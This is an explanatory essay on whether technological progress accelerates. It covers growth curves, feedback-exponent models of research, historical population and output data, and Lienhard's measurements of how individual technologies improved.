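# The intuition that technological progress accelerates, and why recent technologies seem surprising

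## What does it mean to say that technology is speeding up?

Accelerating change is the idea that technological progress gets faster over time. Economists, historians and futurists have argued about it for more than a century, and many people who have read none of them consider it common sense. Two everyday intuitions contribute to the idea.

One idea is that better technology makes further progress faster. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives an example in PBS's *Technopessimism Is Bunk*. Inventors made telescopes, microscopes and vacuum pumps. Galileo, Boyle and Newton needed such instruments for much of their science, which then helped people build better technology.

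The other intuition is that people find a technology astonishing because it came only recently, or because it seemed far off until just before it came. Flight is a common example. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, for less than a minute, and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later. In *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023), Max Roser points out that many people lived to see both.

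How fast technology progresses and how fast it seems to progress are separate questions, though much writing on the subject confuses them. Measurement could in principle support or refute the claim that tools speed up the making of better tools, whereas astonishment at a new invention is a fact about the person who is astonished.

### Weak and strong acceleration

A car accelerates when its speed rises. The "speed" of a technology is less obvious, because it could mean the amount gained each year or the percentage gained each year, and these often give different answers about whether progress is accelerating. The table shows three imaginary technologies that all start at a level of 100. Brackets give the gain over the previous year, as an amount and as a percentage.

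| | Gains 10 a year | Grows 10% a year | Growth rate climbs: 10%, 12%, 14% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 110 (+10; 10%) | 110 (+10; 10%) | 110 (+10; 10%) |
| Year 2 | 120 (+10; 9.1%) | 121 (+11; 10%) | 123.2 (+13.2; 12%) |
| Year 3 | 130 (+10; 8.3%) | 133.1 (+12.1; 10%) | 140.4 (+17.2; 14%) |
| Year 10 | 200 (+10; 5.3%) | 259.4 (+23.6; 10%) | 562.9 (+123.1; 28%) |
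| Time for first doubling | 10 years | 7.3 years | 5.2 years |
| Time for second doubling | 20 years | 7.3 years | 3.4 years |

Weak acceleration means that the amount gained each year grows, even if the percentage growth rate is constant or falling. The technology that grows 10% a year accelerates in this sense, adding more than twice as much in the tenth year as in the first. Yearly gains of 10, 10.5 and 11 would also qualify, although the percentage growth rate then drops from 10% to about 9%. Strong acceleration, which only the right-hand column shows, means that the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The technology that gains 10 a year does not accelerate in either sense.

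Weak acceleration is enough to make people feel that technology is speeding up, because they mostly notice the amount of change. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) gives an example in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. During the 1980s, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public didn't notice. A decade later, it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also in two years, and the effect was conspicuous. The growth rate was the same both times, but the second increase added a thousand times as many nodes.

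Growth at a constant percentage also means that most progress is always recent. At 10% a year, half of the present level has always come in the last 7.3 years. The blogger Scott Alexander calculates in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that if world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during one man's life, then about 66% of all absolute progress happened in that life. He contrasts this with relative progress. The Agricultural Revolution might have raised a yield from 10 bushels to 100, a tenfold increase. A new tractor that raises a yield of 10,000 bushels by 1% adds more grain, but few people would call it the bigger advance.

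Steady progress can look like a sudden leap. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. The model assumes that people are much less sensitive to differences in intelligence far below the human level than to differences near it, and represents this by letting the machine's apparent intelligence grow as e^(a+bt). Observers then see a long flat stretch followed by a "surprising" jump, although the machine has gained the same amount every year. Sandberg offers no measurements to support this guess about perception, but the model is enough to show that the sudden arrival of a technology is poor evidence that progress suddenly sped up.

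### Growth curves and doubling time

The easiest way to tell the curves apart is by their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time is also constant. In the middle column, every doubling takes 7.3 years. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". At 1% a year, a quantity takes about 70 years to double.

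Superexponential growth is sustained strong acceleration, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes 5.2 years, the second 3.4 and the third 2.7. The level climbs steeply but remains finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, a superexponential curve whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that a technology's first doubling takes eight years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ...) add up to sixteen years, so infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. World population followed a curve of this type for a long time, and the curve would have reached infinity in 2026. Singularity Hypothesis' *Singularity as Phase Transition* (2011) describes how falling fertility rates were already breaking the trend well before then.

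A hyperbolic curve can be useful even to people who don't expect infinite growth. It can fit the data well for centuries and then fail as the date when it reaches infinity approaches. Sandberg quotes other modellers who read the infinite point as a warning of an abrupt change in the pattern of growth. He also complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that everyone who uses it expects literal infinity. He lists nine meanings of the term, with separate entries for accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress, and finds few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. The curve a self-improving technology would follow depends on how strongly its current level affects its rate of improvement.

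### Progress in what?

No single number measures the level of technology, though all of this assumes one. "Progress" may refer to how well a machine performs, how many inventions people make, economic output, or how much daily life changes. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* (2013), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, compared several measures and found different trends. Computer processing power was growing exponentially, while patents were increasing much more slowly. Energy use tended to grow exponentially at first and then depart from that trend, and recent growth in economic output had been weak.

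Each measure has a flaw. A patent may cover an invention as important as the microchip or one that hardly matters, and companies sometimes file patents only to defend themselves. Energy use doesn't account for efficiency. A driver uses more energy than a passenger on a fast train and may still arrive later. Economists usually prefer productivity, meaning output per hour of work, but they have to measure output in prices, which change with demand as well as supply, and combine industries whose productivity may be moving in opposite directions.

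The gap between performance and value matters most for computing, which has the most dramatic curves. ITIF (2019) argues that a computer twice as fast as the old one is not twice as valuable, since it mostly does the same things, some of them a bit faster. Daily life can change even less. Discover's *Slow Forward* observed that microwave ovens, oil rigs and international phone calls worked more efficiently than they had decades earlier but felt much the same to use. The space shuttle looked like the height of modernity, but it was a 1970s design full of 1960s technology.

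Speeding up could also mean that people adopt new products faster. The Harvard Business Review reported that the telephone took decades to reach half of households and the cellphone five years or less, and concluded that adoption is speeding up. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) accepts that the data are pretty accurate but calls the conclusion only partly true, and disputes the suggestion that ever faster adoption is a built-in feature of technology. The comparison measures how fast inventions spread, which can be quick even in a decade that produces few of them.

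The same anecdote can be used to argue that technological progress is speeding up or slowing down. Neil Armstrong invited Charles Lindbergh, the pioneer of long-distance flight, to watch the launch of Apollo 11 in 1969. Scientific American uses the story to show how fast technology advanced in the twentieth century, then says that progress in the present century "isn't what it used to be". Someone who looks at computer chips and someone who looks at kitchens and airports can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

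### A short history of the belief

The belief that technology is speeding up is much older than the computer. In October 1910, the Chicago architect and planner Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that knowledge was widening in a "geometric ratio", and that a mighty change had come about in fifty years, "our pace of development having immensely accelerated". The conference's transactions are in the Royal Institute of British Architects' *Town planning conference, London 10-15 October 1910* (1911). Growth in a geometric ratio is growth by a constant factor, so Burnham's claim, taken literally, describes weak acceleration.

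Others shared Burnham's view. In May of the same year, *The Pace of the World* (1910), in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age, repeated Lord Avebury's remark that, though not yet 80, he was older than any railway, telegraph or telephone company in the world. The newspaper thought 80 years was too long a period to consider and proposed the nine years of King Edward's reign instead. Winston Churchill wrote in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931) that "the speed is constantly quickening". *Technology Trouble Maker or Trouble Shooter* (1949), in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, called the acceleration of technology a "horribly obvious" proposition. In *The Big Change*, Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) thought that an observer at mid-century would feel much the same bewilderment that the historian Henry Adams had felt in 1904.

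The agreement among these witnesses is weaker evidence than it seems. Under exponential growth, each generation sees larger gains than any before it, even at a constant growth rate. Each generation would also say that technology was speeding up if people remembered recent inventions better than old ones. ITIF raises this possibility when it asks how many people recall the excitement over the audio cassette and the computer mouse.

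The most quoted sentence in this history comes from *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers, including Kurzweil, present them as von Neumann's. Ulam adds no date, measure or argument. Von Neumann did hold a similar view. His essay *Can We Survive Technology?* describes an "accelerating industrial revolution", though his concern there was that the revolution had run out of geographical and political room to expand safely.

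Kurzweil formulated the belief as the law of accelerating returns. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and describes two feedback loops. First, each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Second, as a process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which raise the rate of exponential growth itself. A particular method, such as shrinking transistors, delivers exponential growth until its potential runs out and another method replaces it, a change Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift. His evidence includes a timeline of milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and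 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Those computing figures describe strong acceleration, but Kurzweil's most famous claim requires much less. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every decade is exponential growth at a constant percentage rate, and if that rate holds until 2100, the total is nearly 15,000 years of progress, most of Kurzweil's figure.

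In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil calculates that the whole twentieth century made as much progress as 20 years would at the rate of 2000. He expects the next 20 years' worth to take 14 years and the 20 after that to take seven. Steady percentage growth also produces equal gains in ever shorter times, although the pattern sounds like strong acceleration. A technology that starts at 100 points and grows 10% a year needs 7.3 years to gain its first 100 points, 4.3 for the next 100 and 3.0 for the 100 after that.

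Sandberg classes the law under both accelerating change and self-improving technology, and one part could be true without the other. A reader may accept that computing sped up as Kurzweil plots it, but doubt that better computers caused the speedup or that anything outside computing sped up at the same rate.

### Recency and prior nearness

Kurzweil supports his case partly by remarking that the Web "didn't exist at all a decade ago". Such remarks are common, and they conflate two senses in which the time before a technology can be recent.

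Recency is how little time has passed since a technology arrived. It can be established from dates alone, and it diminishes as the technology ages. The Web was about ten years old when Kurzweil wrote and is well over thirty now. Recency alone is not evidence of speed. If inventors produced one great invention every decade, there would always be one less than ten years old.

Prior nearness is how close a technology seemed shortly before it arrived. It depends on what people believed at the time, so it does not change as years pass, although people's memory of it may. Virtual reality shows how prior nearness can differ from recency. Bring the Donuts' *The Future Was Already Here*, written when high-end headsets had been on sale for only a few months, describes a man who had already opened a virtual reality shop by August 1995. The headsets were new, but enthusiasts had thought them nearly ready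 for two decades. According to the piece, technology always seems "almost here" until it arrives, and then people marvel at how instantly it came.

The reverse can also happen, when experts predict that a device is decades away and someone builds it the next year. On the day it appears, the device has the same recency as the headset, but its prior nearness is very low, which we know from the forecasts experts made beforehand.

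## Does better technology make further progress faster?

Better technology can make further progress faster only by helping the people who work on the next improvement. It can help them in several ways, most of which have good historical examples. But other forces make each improvement harder than the last, so whether progress accelerates, and in which sense, depends on the balance between the two.

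### How technology helps research

Technology helps further progress most directly through tools. Machinists use machine tools to make machines, oil companies burn oil to drill for oil, and engineers design computers on computers. Roots of Progress' newsletter essay *Flywheels of progress* gives these examples. Scientific instruments, such as Mokyr's examples of telescopes and vacuum pumps, help less directly, through the science they make possible. The science of electromagnetism, for instance, gave engineers electric power and electronic communication.

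Accumulated knowledge also works like a tool. The economist Paul Romer argued that an engineer today gets more done than an equally trained engineer of a century ago, because other people have solved many design problems in the meantime.

Better technology also helps fund research, because each rise in productivity leaves a larger surplus, and people can spend some of it on further invention. When half the workforce had to farm, societies had little to spare for experiments, and Renaissance scientists relied on rich patrons. Better transport helps by enlarging markets, since a factory that makes threshing machines needs more customers than a single village has.

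A larger population contains more inventors. William Petty, an early writer on taxation, remarked in 1682 that you are more likely to find an ingenious and curious man among 4 million people than among 400. The extra inventors benefit everyone, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Thomas Jefferson compared receiving an idea to lighting a candle from someone else's, which leaves the other person no darker. The economist Charles Jones quotes both men in *Growth and Ideas* (2004) and describes how population growth and new ideas could speed each other up. Suppose that a small ancient population takes 1,000 years to discover a new idea. The idea lets the same land feed more people, and the population grows until everyone is as poor as before. With more people to think of ideas, the next one takes only 800 years.

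Jones also describes a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas divided humanity into five groups that had little contact until European ships arrived: the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, which probably had fewer than 500 inhabitants. All five had presumably started with similar tools. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The Old World was sending out explorers, the Americas had cities and agriculture, and Australians had boomerangs and sophisticated stone tools. Tasmania had changed little, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Chance alone would produce an exact match among five regions once in 120 times. However, larger land masses also had more plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation.

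This feedback has since weakened and may have reversed. During the twentieth century, technology, wealth and education lowered birth rates, and Roots of Progress suggests that slower population growth could seriously limit progress.

Faster communication lets researchers build on each other's results sooner. Sandberg summarises an argument by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen: people who share a medium don't have to solve the same problem twice, a better medium spreads solutions faster, and some of those solutions improve the medium itself.

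### New combinations of old parts

New ideas often combine old ones, as Jones (2021) illustrates with two examples in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. A modern machine for making computer chips combines parts from 5,000 suppliers. The economist W. Brian Arthur calls this process combinatorial evolution. Every technology consists of simpler technologies, so each invention can become part of later ones.

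The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. If a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient, ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, twenty allow about a million, and thirty allow about a billion. If the order matters, the numbers are larger still. Someone who had tried one ordering of twenty objects every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of the possible orderings.

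Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modeled growth as a process of combining existing ideas into new ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. He concluded that people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than any shortage of possibilities does, so invention need not explode as the possible combinations multiply. For example, a laboratory that can test 100 compounds a year gains little when the number of untested compounds rises from a billion to a trillion.

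Most combinations are also useless. When Romer presented calculations like these at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most of the combinations must be like chicken ice cream.

Jones turns the objection into a model. Each recipe has a random quality, very good recipes are very rare, and people use only the best one they have found. In the simplest version of the model, going from a thousand tested recipes to a million makes the best one only about twice as good, because each record is harder to beat than the last. The quality of the best recipe therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though the number of possible recipes grows much faster. The result is exponential growth, and only if the number of ingredients people have explored also grows exponentially.

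An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum does not include combinations and predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas. In Jones's model, the flow has to rise because each new idea is a smaller step. Annual numbers of patents and academic publications have risen sharply, which supports Jones's model, though neither is a very good measure of the number of valuable new ideas.

### What slows research down

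New ideas tend to become harder to find as people use up the easier ones, just as each fish in a pond of only 100 is harder to catch than the last. Economists call this "fishing out". Drug research has a version called the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to be better than all the good drugs that doctors can already prescribe.

Doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas, because two laboratories may race to make the same discovery and a large team spends much of its time on coordination.

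A third obstacle is the time needed to learn a field. *Draft for comment*, an essay on growth theory for the Roots of Progress website, explains that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to study longer before they can add to it. If a scientist who retires at 65 starts original work at 30 instead of 22, they have 35 years to do it instead of 43. Researchers also have to specialise more, which makes it harder to connect distant fields.

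Better tools do not shorten every step. A plant breeder's project might require ten months of calculation and two months of waiting for seedlings to grow. A computer ten times faster would cut the project from twelve months to three, but an infinitely fast one would save only one month more. In a paper summarised in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones suggest that the growth of a whole economy may similarly depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

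Technology can weaken some of these obstacles. Search engines reduce the time it takes to find earlier work, and a new telescope gives astronomers more to discover. *Draft for comment* argues that ideas get harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them. If so, listing the forces on each side cannot show whether better technology speeds up further progress, and we need a way to express their net strength.

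### The feedback exponent

Economists often use this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it grows per year. The constant k sets the general pace. The feedback exponent, r, measures how strongly the level of technology speeds up further progress. It is higher if better tools make research easier, and lower if fishing out makes new ideas harder to find.

When technology becomes twice as good, r determines how much people add to it each year. If r is 0, they add the same amount as before. If r is 0.5, they add about 1.4 times as much, and if r is 1, twice as much. If r is negative, they add less, because the lost opportunities outweigh the better tools.

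The table shows three cases, all with k = 0.1 and A starting at 1, so each technology initially grows at 10% a year.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after t years | (1 + 0.05t)² | e^(0.1t) | 1/(1 − 0.05t)² |
| First doubling, from 1 to 2 | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Second doubling, from 2 to 4 | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Third doubling, from 4 to 8 | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
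| Later doublings | Each takes 41% longer than the last | Each takes 6.9 years | Each takes 29% less time than the last, and the level reaches infinity at year 20 |

In the left-hand column, where r is 0.5, better technology does make further progress faster. The technology gains 0.1 a year at the start and 0.2 a year by year 20, twice as much. But by then its level has risen from 1 to 4, so the growth rate has halved from 10% a year to 5%.

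If r is above 0, the yearly gain grows as technology improves, so the everyday intuition is true in the weak sense. Strong acceleration requires r above 1, which means that doubling technology more than doubles the speed at which people add to it. That is a much stronger condition than better tools speeding up progress at all.

Growth stays exponential at a steady rate only if r is exactly 1, and small differences in r eventually matter a great deal. If r is 1, the technology in the table is still growing at 10% a year after a century. If r is 0.9, its growth rate has halved by then, and if r is 1.1, the formula reaches infinity in year 100. This leads to an objection that economists call the linearity critique. Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, and it would be a strange coincidence if r were exactly 1.

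The value of r also depends on what A measures, so a claim about r means little unless it specifies A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, which corresponds to an r of 0. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so if we instead measure the programs by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength, they have improved exponentially, with an r of 1.

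The infinity in the right-hand column also depends on the assumption that every improvement starts to help immediately. In reality, people have to design a new tool, build it and learn to use it before it speeds anything up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If the technology with r = 1.5 could improve only once a year, with each step based on its level at the start of that year, it would reach about 53 in year 20 instead of infinity, though its growth rate would still be rising.

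The paper proves that a technology can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. It would shrink quickly enough if each loop took half as long as the one before, just as each doubling time of a hyperbolic curve is half the previous one. If the loops instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time has no limit, and the level stays finite at every date. Because seedlings need two months to grow, the plant breeder can't reach infinity at a finite date. Progress could still accelerate strongly, because the gain from each loop could keep getting larger.

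### From "faster" to "ever faster growth"

People often argue for weak acceleration and then conclude that strong acceleration is happening. Roots of Progress writes that progress is exponential, or even superexponential over long periods, because it "builds on itself". But progress also builds on itself when r is 0.5, and the growth rate then falls. The essay needs a further claim to get exponential growth, which is that an economy invests a constant share of its resources and earns a constant return. It gets superexponential growth by adding that events such as the Industrial Revolution occasionally move the economy into a faster mode. These additional claims about economics and history may be correct, but they need their own evidence.

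Kurzweil makes a similar jump in his law of accelerating returns. He goes from the claim that better methods help create still better ones to the claim that the rate of progress grows exponentially. If r were 0.5, better methods would still help create better ones, but the rate would grow only linearly, from 0.1 to 0.2 over the first 20 years and to 0.3 over the next 20. His second feedback loop, in which successful technologies attract more resources, could raise the exponent above 1. Whether it does depends on how much money they attract and how much progress it produces.

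Even professional economists have had to assume a value for r. Romer's 1990 growth model effectively sets it to 1. *Draft for comment* recounts that Romer admitted exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that he chose the assumption partly for mathematical convenience.

As ideas get harder to find, growth would have to slow down if the number of researchers stayed the same, but adding researchers can offset the difficulty.

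### Adding the researchers

In Romer's model, more researchers mean a higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejected this prediction, since the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen about fivefold between 1950 and 1987 without any comparable rise in growth. His alternative gives researchers and fishing out separate terms. With a constant k for the general pace, the version in Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, is:

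dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and if λ is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as many. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly it gets harder to improve technology by a given percentage. If the number of researchers is fixed, the equation reduces to the earlier one, with r equal to 1 − β. Any β above 0 puts r below 1, and a β above 1 makes r negative. Jones estimates that r is about 0.8 for the density of computer chips but about −2 for the US economy as a whole, so even the weak form of the intuition would fail for the economy if the number of researchers stayed fixed.

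Growth in the number of researchers can keep progress from slowing. The technology with r = 0.5 had doublings that took 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years. If k stays at 0.1, λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, that technology instead grows by a steady 10% a year and doubles every 6.9 years, the same as with r = 1. In just under 14 years, the number of researchers doubles and technology quadruples. Each researcher then contributes half as large a percentage improvement as before, but there are twice as many researchers, so the growth rate stays the same.

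In this model, the long-run growth rate of technology is λ times the growth rate of the number of researchers, divided by β. If λ were 0.5 in the example, technology would eventually grow 5% a year instead of 10%.

In this model, steady exponential growth is much less of a coincidence, because it is possible with any β above 0. It still requires something else to grow exponentially, but in the long run that is the population, which naturally tends to grow in proportion to its size. Jones gives the example of bacteria that double every 20 minutes, which would match the mass of the Earth within two days if they had unlimited food.

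It also means that steady exponential growth is poor evidence that r is 1. Someone who saw only the 10% growth in the example could not tell whether r was 1 with a constant number of researchers or 0.5 with a growing one. If the number of researchers then stayed constant, growth would continue at 10% if r were 1, but if r were 0.5, the next three doublings would take 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years.

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, as a growing share of people go into research. But that share can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth must eventually run out. Jones also points to largely unused research talent in countries such as China and India, and among women who faced barriers to becoming inventors.

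All of this assumes that the number of researchers grows independently of technology. If better technology leads to more researchers, their contribution becomes part of the feedback. Suppose that every doubling of technology also doubles the number of researchers. The exponent for the whole loop is then 1 − β + λ, which in the example is 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. Technology now doubles in ever shorter times, as in the right-hand column of the table, even though its growth would be slower than exponential with a fixed number of researchers.

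Better farming may have sped up later progress by allowing populations to grow, which meant more people who could invent things. Falling birth rates have since weakened this link between better technology and more human researchers. In models where AI does the research, the link returns because better AI adds to the research workforce. Capital can also help progress accelerate. Sandberg describes an extended growth model in which past inventions and accumulated capital can together produce explosive growth with a fixed population, even when neither could do so alone.

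## Has technological progress sped up in fact?

If better farming fed more people, and more people invented more things, growth should have sped up over the millennia in the strong sense. Nobody measured technology in the distant past, so economists use population as a rough gauge of it. They can do this because, until about 1800, better technology mostly increased the number of people rather than income per person.

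### A million years of population

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model on this idea. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. Population in turn rises as fast as technology allows. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size:

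dp/dt = c × p²

Here p is the population and c is a constant. This is the feedback equation with population in place of technology and an exponent of 2, which is above the threshold of 1 for strong acceleration. A population of 200 million should grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a population of 100 million.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods going back a million years. The table shows some of his figures, with the doubling times that the growth rates imply.

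| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 500 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
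| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

The growth rate rose about 7,000-fold between the first row and 1960, though not smoothly. It was higher in 1000 BC than in AD 1. The population hardly grew between 200 and 400, and it fell in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people.

Kremer estimated from the data that the growth rate varied with population raised to a power between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the method. The model predicts a power of 1, and any power above 0 would mean strong acceleration. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results, as did separate figures for Europe, China and India.

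Two quantities that both rise over time will often appear related. Kremer answers that few things have risen at an ever faster rate, and that the calendar year by itself explains almost nothing. He concedes that some exponential functions of the year would explain growth as well as population does. His comparison of the five regions that rising seas cut off from one another is better evidence, since the same amount of time passed in all of them. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, which is also their order by land area.

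### From people to output

Population stopped being a good gauge of technology once richer families began to have fewer children. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) instead uses the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to about $74 trillion in 2019.

Exponential growth fits this series badly. A curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger fits very well. On that curve, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast, and the economy reaches infinite size in 2047. Roodman wondered whether the infinity came from ignoring history's accidents, so he added random shocks to the model and could then generate thousands of alternative histories. In some of them growth takes off millennia early, and in others it still hasn't taken off by the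 year 5000. The model still reached infinity with the shocks included, and when it started from 2019, the median date was still 2047, give or take 16 years.

He then tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given date and comparing its predictions for the next date with actual output. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, output on three given dates in a row would exceed the 90th percentile only about once in a thousand times. The nineteenth-century industrial economy grew faster than even an accelerating trend can easily explain.

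Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman's curve implies growth of about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, but world output grew 3.7% a year, doubling over the 19 years. Part of that growth came from countries such as China catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots the same history as a series of doubling times, which shrink along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. The world left that line in about 1960, hence the title. The population curve that reaches infinity in 2026 comes from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who in 1960 jokingly gave the exact date as Friday, 13 November. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

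### One acceleration or several eras?

The smooth curve depends heavily on figures for ancient times, which are unreliable. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history most of this research relies on, admitted half-jokingly that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data that economists had not used before, and found little sign that growth rates rose steadily before modern times. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend does. He adds that Kremer's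 model probably overstates how much of early growth came from innovation.

The main alternative to the smooth curve, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson (2000), is a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Growth was faster in the farming era than in the hunting era, and much faster still in the industrial era. Hanson's and Kremer's world output series both use McEvedy and Jones's population estimates back to 10,000 BC, so the two theories are largely competing descriptions of the same guesses.

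An error in those guesses can reverse the result. Kremer's figure of 170 million people in AD 1 implies that population growth sped up, from 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years to 0.061% over the next fifteen hundred. If the true figure was 255 million, which is 50% higher, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this point in a reply to Garfinkel, but not the conclusion. He argued that discarding the doubtful centuries removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth kept rising between 1500 and 2000, the period with the best data, and a constant rate for each era fits that period very badly. A theory with three eras also has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, which lets it fit almost anything. He suspected that people take the eras seriously mainly because they have always heard of an agricultural and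 an industrial revolution. Another commenter found the eras more believable because he could name specific causes for each shift and knew of no equally concrete account of smooth acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a middle position, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Growth has sped up even if the early population estimates are very wrong. To get from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 900 million in 1800, population had to grow by an average of 0.046% a year. If the starting figure is ten times too high or too low, the average is still between 0.03% and 0.07%. In the 1960s the rate was about 2%, and output grew faster than population. Growth therefore accelerated strongly at some point in the last few centuries. It is unknown whether it had already been accelerating for ten thousand years before that, and the data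 may never be good enough to settle the question.

### Do single technologies accelerate?

World output combines the effects of thousands of technologies. To find out whether individual technologies had improved faster over time, the mechanical engineer John Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, collected records for fourteen of them, going back as far as the first mechanical clocks. He chose qualities that engineers had tried hard to improve and that were limited mainly by their ingenuity, so he included the speed of vehicles but not the height of buildings. He calculated how many times better each technology became in thirty years, roughly an inventor's working life.

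| Technology | Quality measured | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 times | 2.3% |
| Steam power | Fuel efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 times | 3.1% |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 times | 2.1% |
| Electric light bulbs | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 times | 6.4% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 times | 8.0% |
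| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 times | 39% |
| Computers | Calculating speed | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion times | 151% |

Lienhard found that each technology improved at its own steady rate for as long as it kept improving. Clocks doubled in accuracy about every thirty years for five centuries. The fastest land vehicles gained about 2% a year from Richard Trevithick's steam carriage of 1803 to the jet-powered cars of the 1960s, even though engineers in the 1960s had far better tools than Trevithick. If better tools made further gains easier, something else made them harder by about as much. Eventually a technology may approach a physical limit, as steam engines did after 1850, or another technology may replace it.

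Newer technologies, however, improved faster than older ones. Technologies that began before the 1830s typically took about forty years to improve by a factor of 2.7. For those that began later, this time halved about every 25 years. Lienhard concluded that technology had begun to "breed more technology" in the 1830s. He linked the change to the rise of professional engineers and research laboratories, so better-organised research may have contributed as much as better tools.

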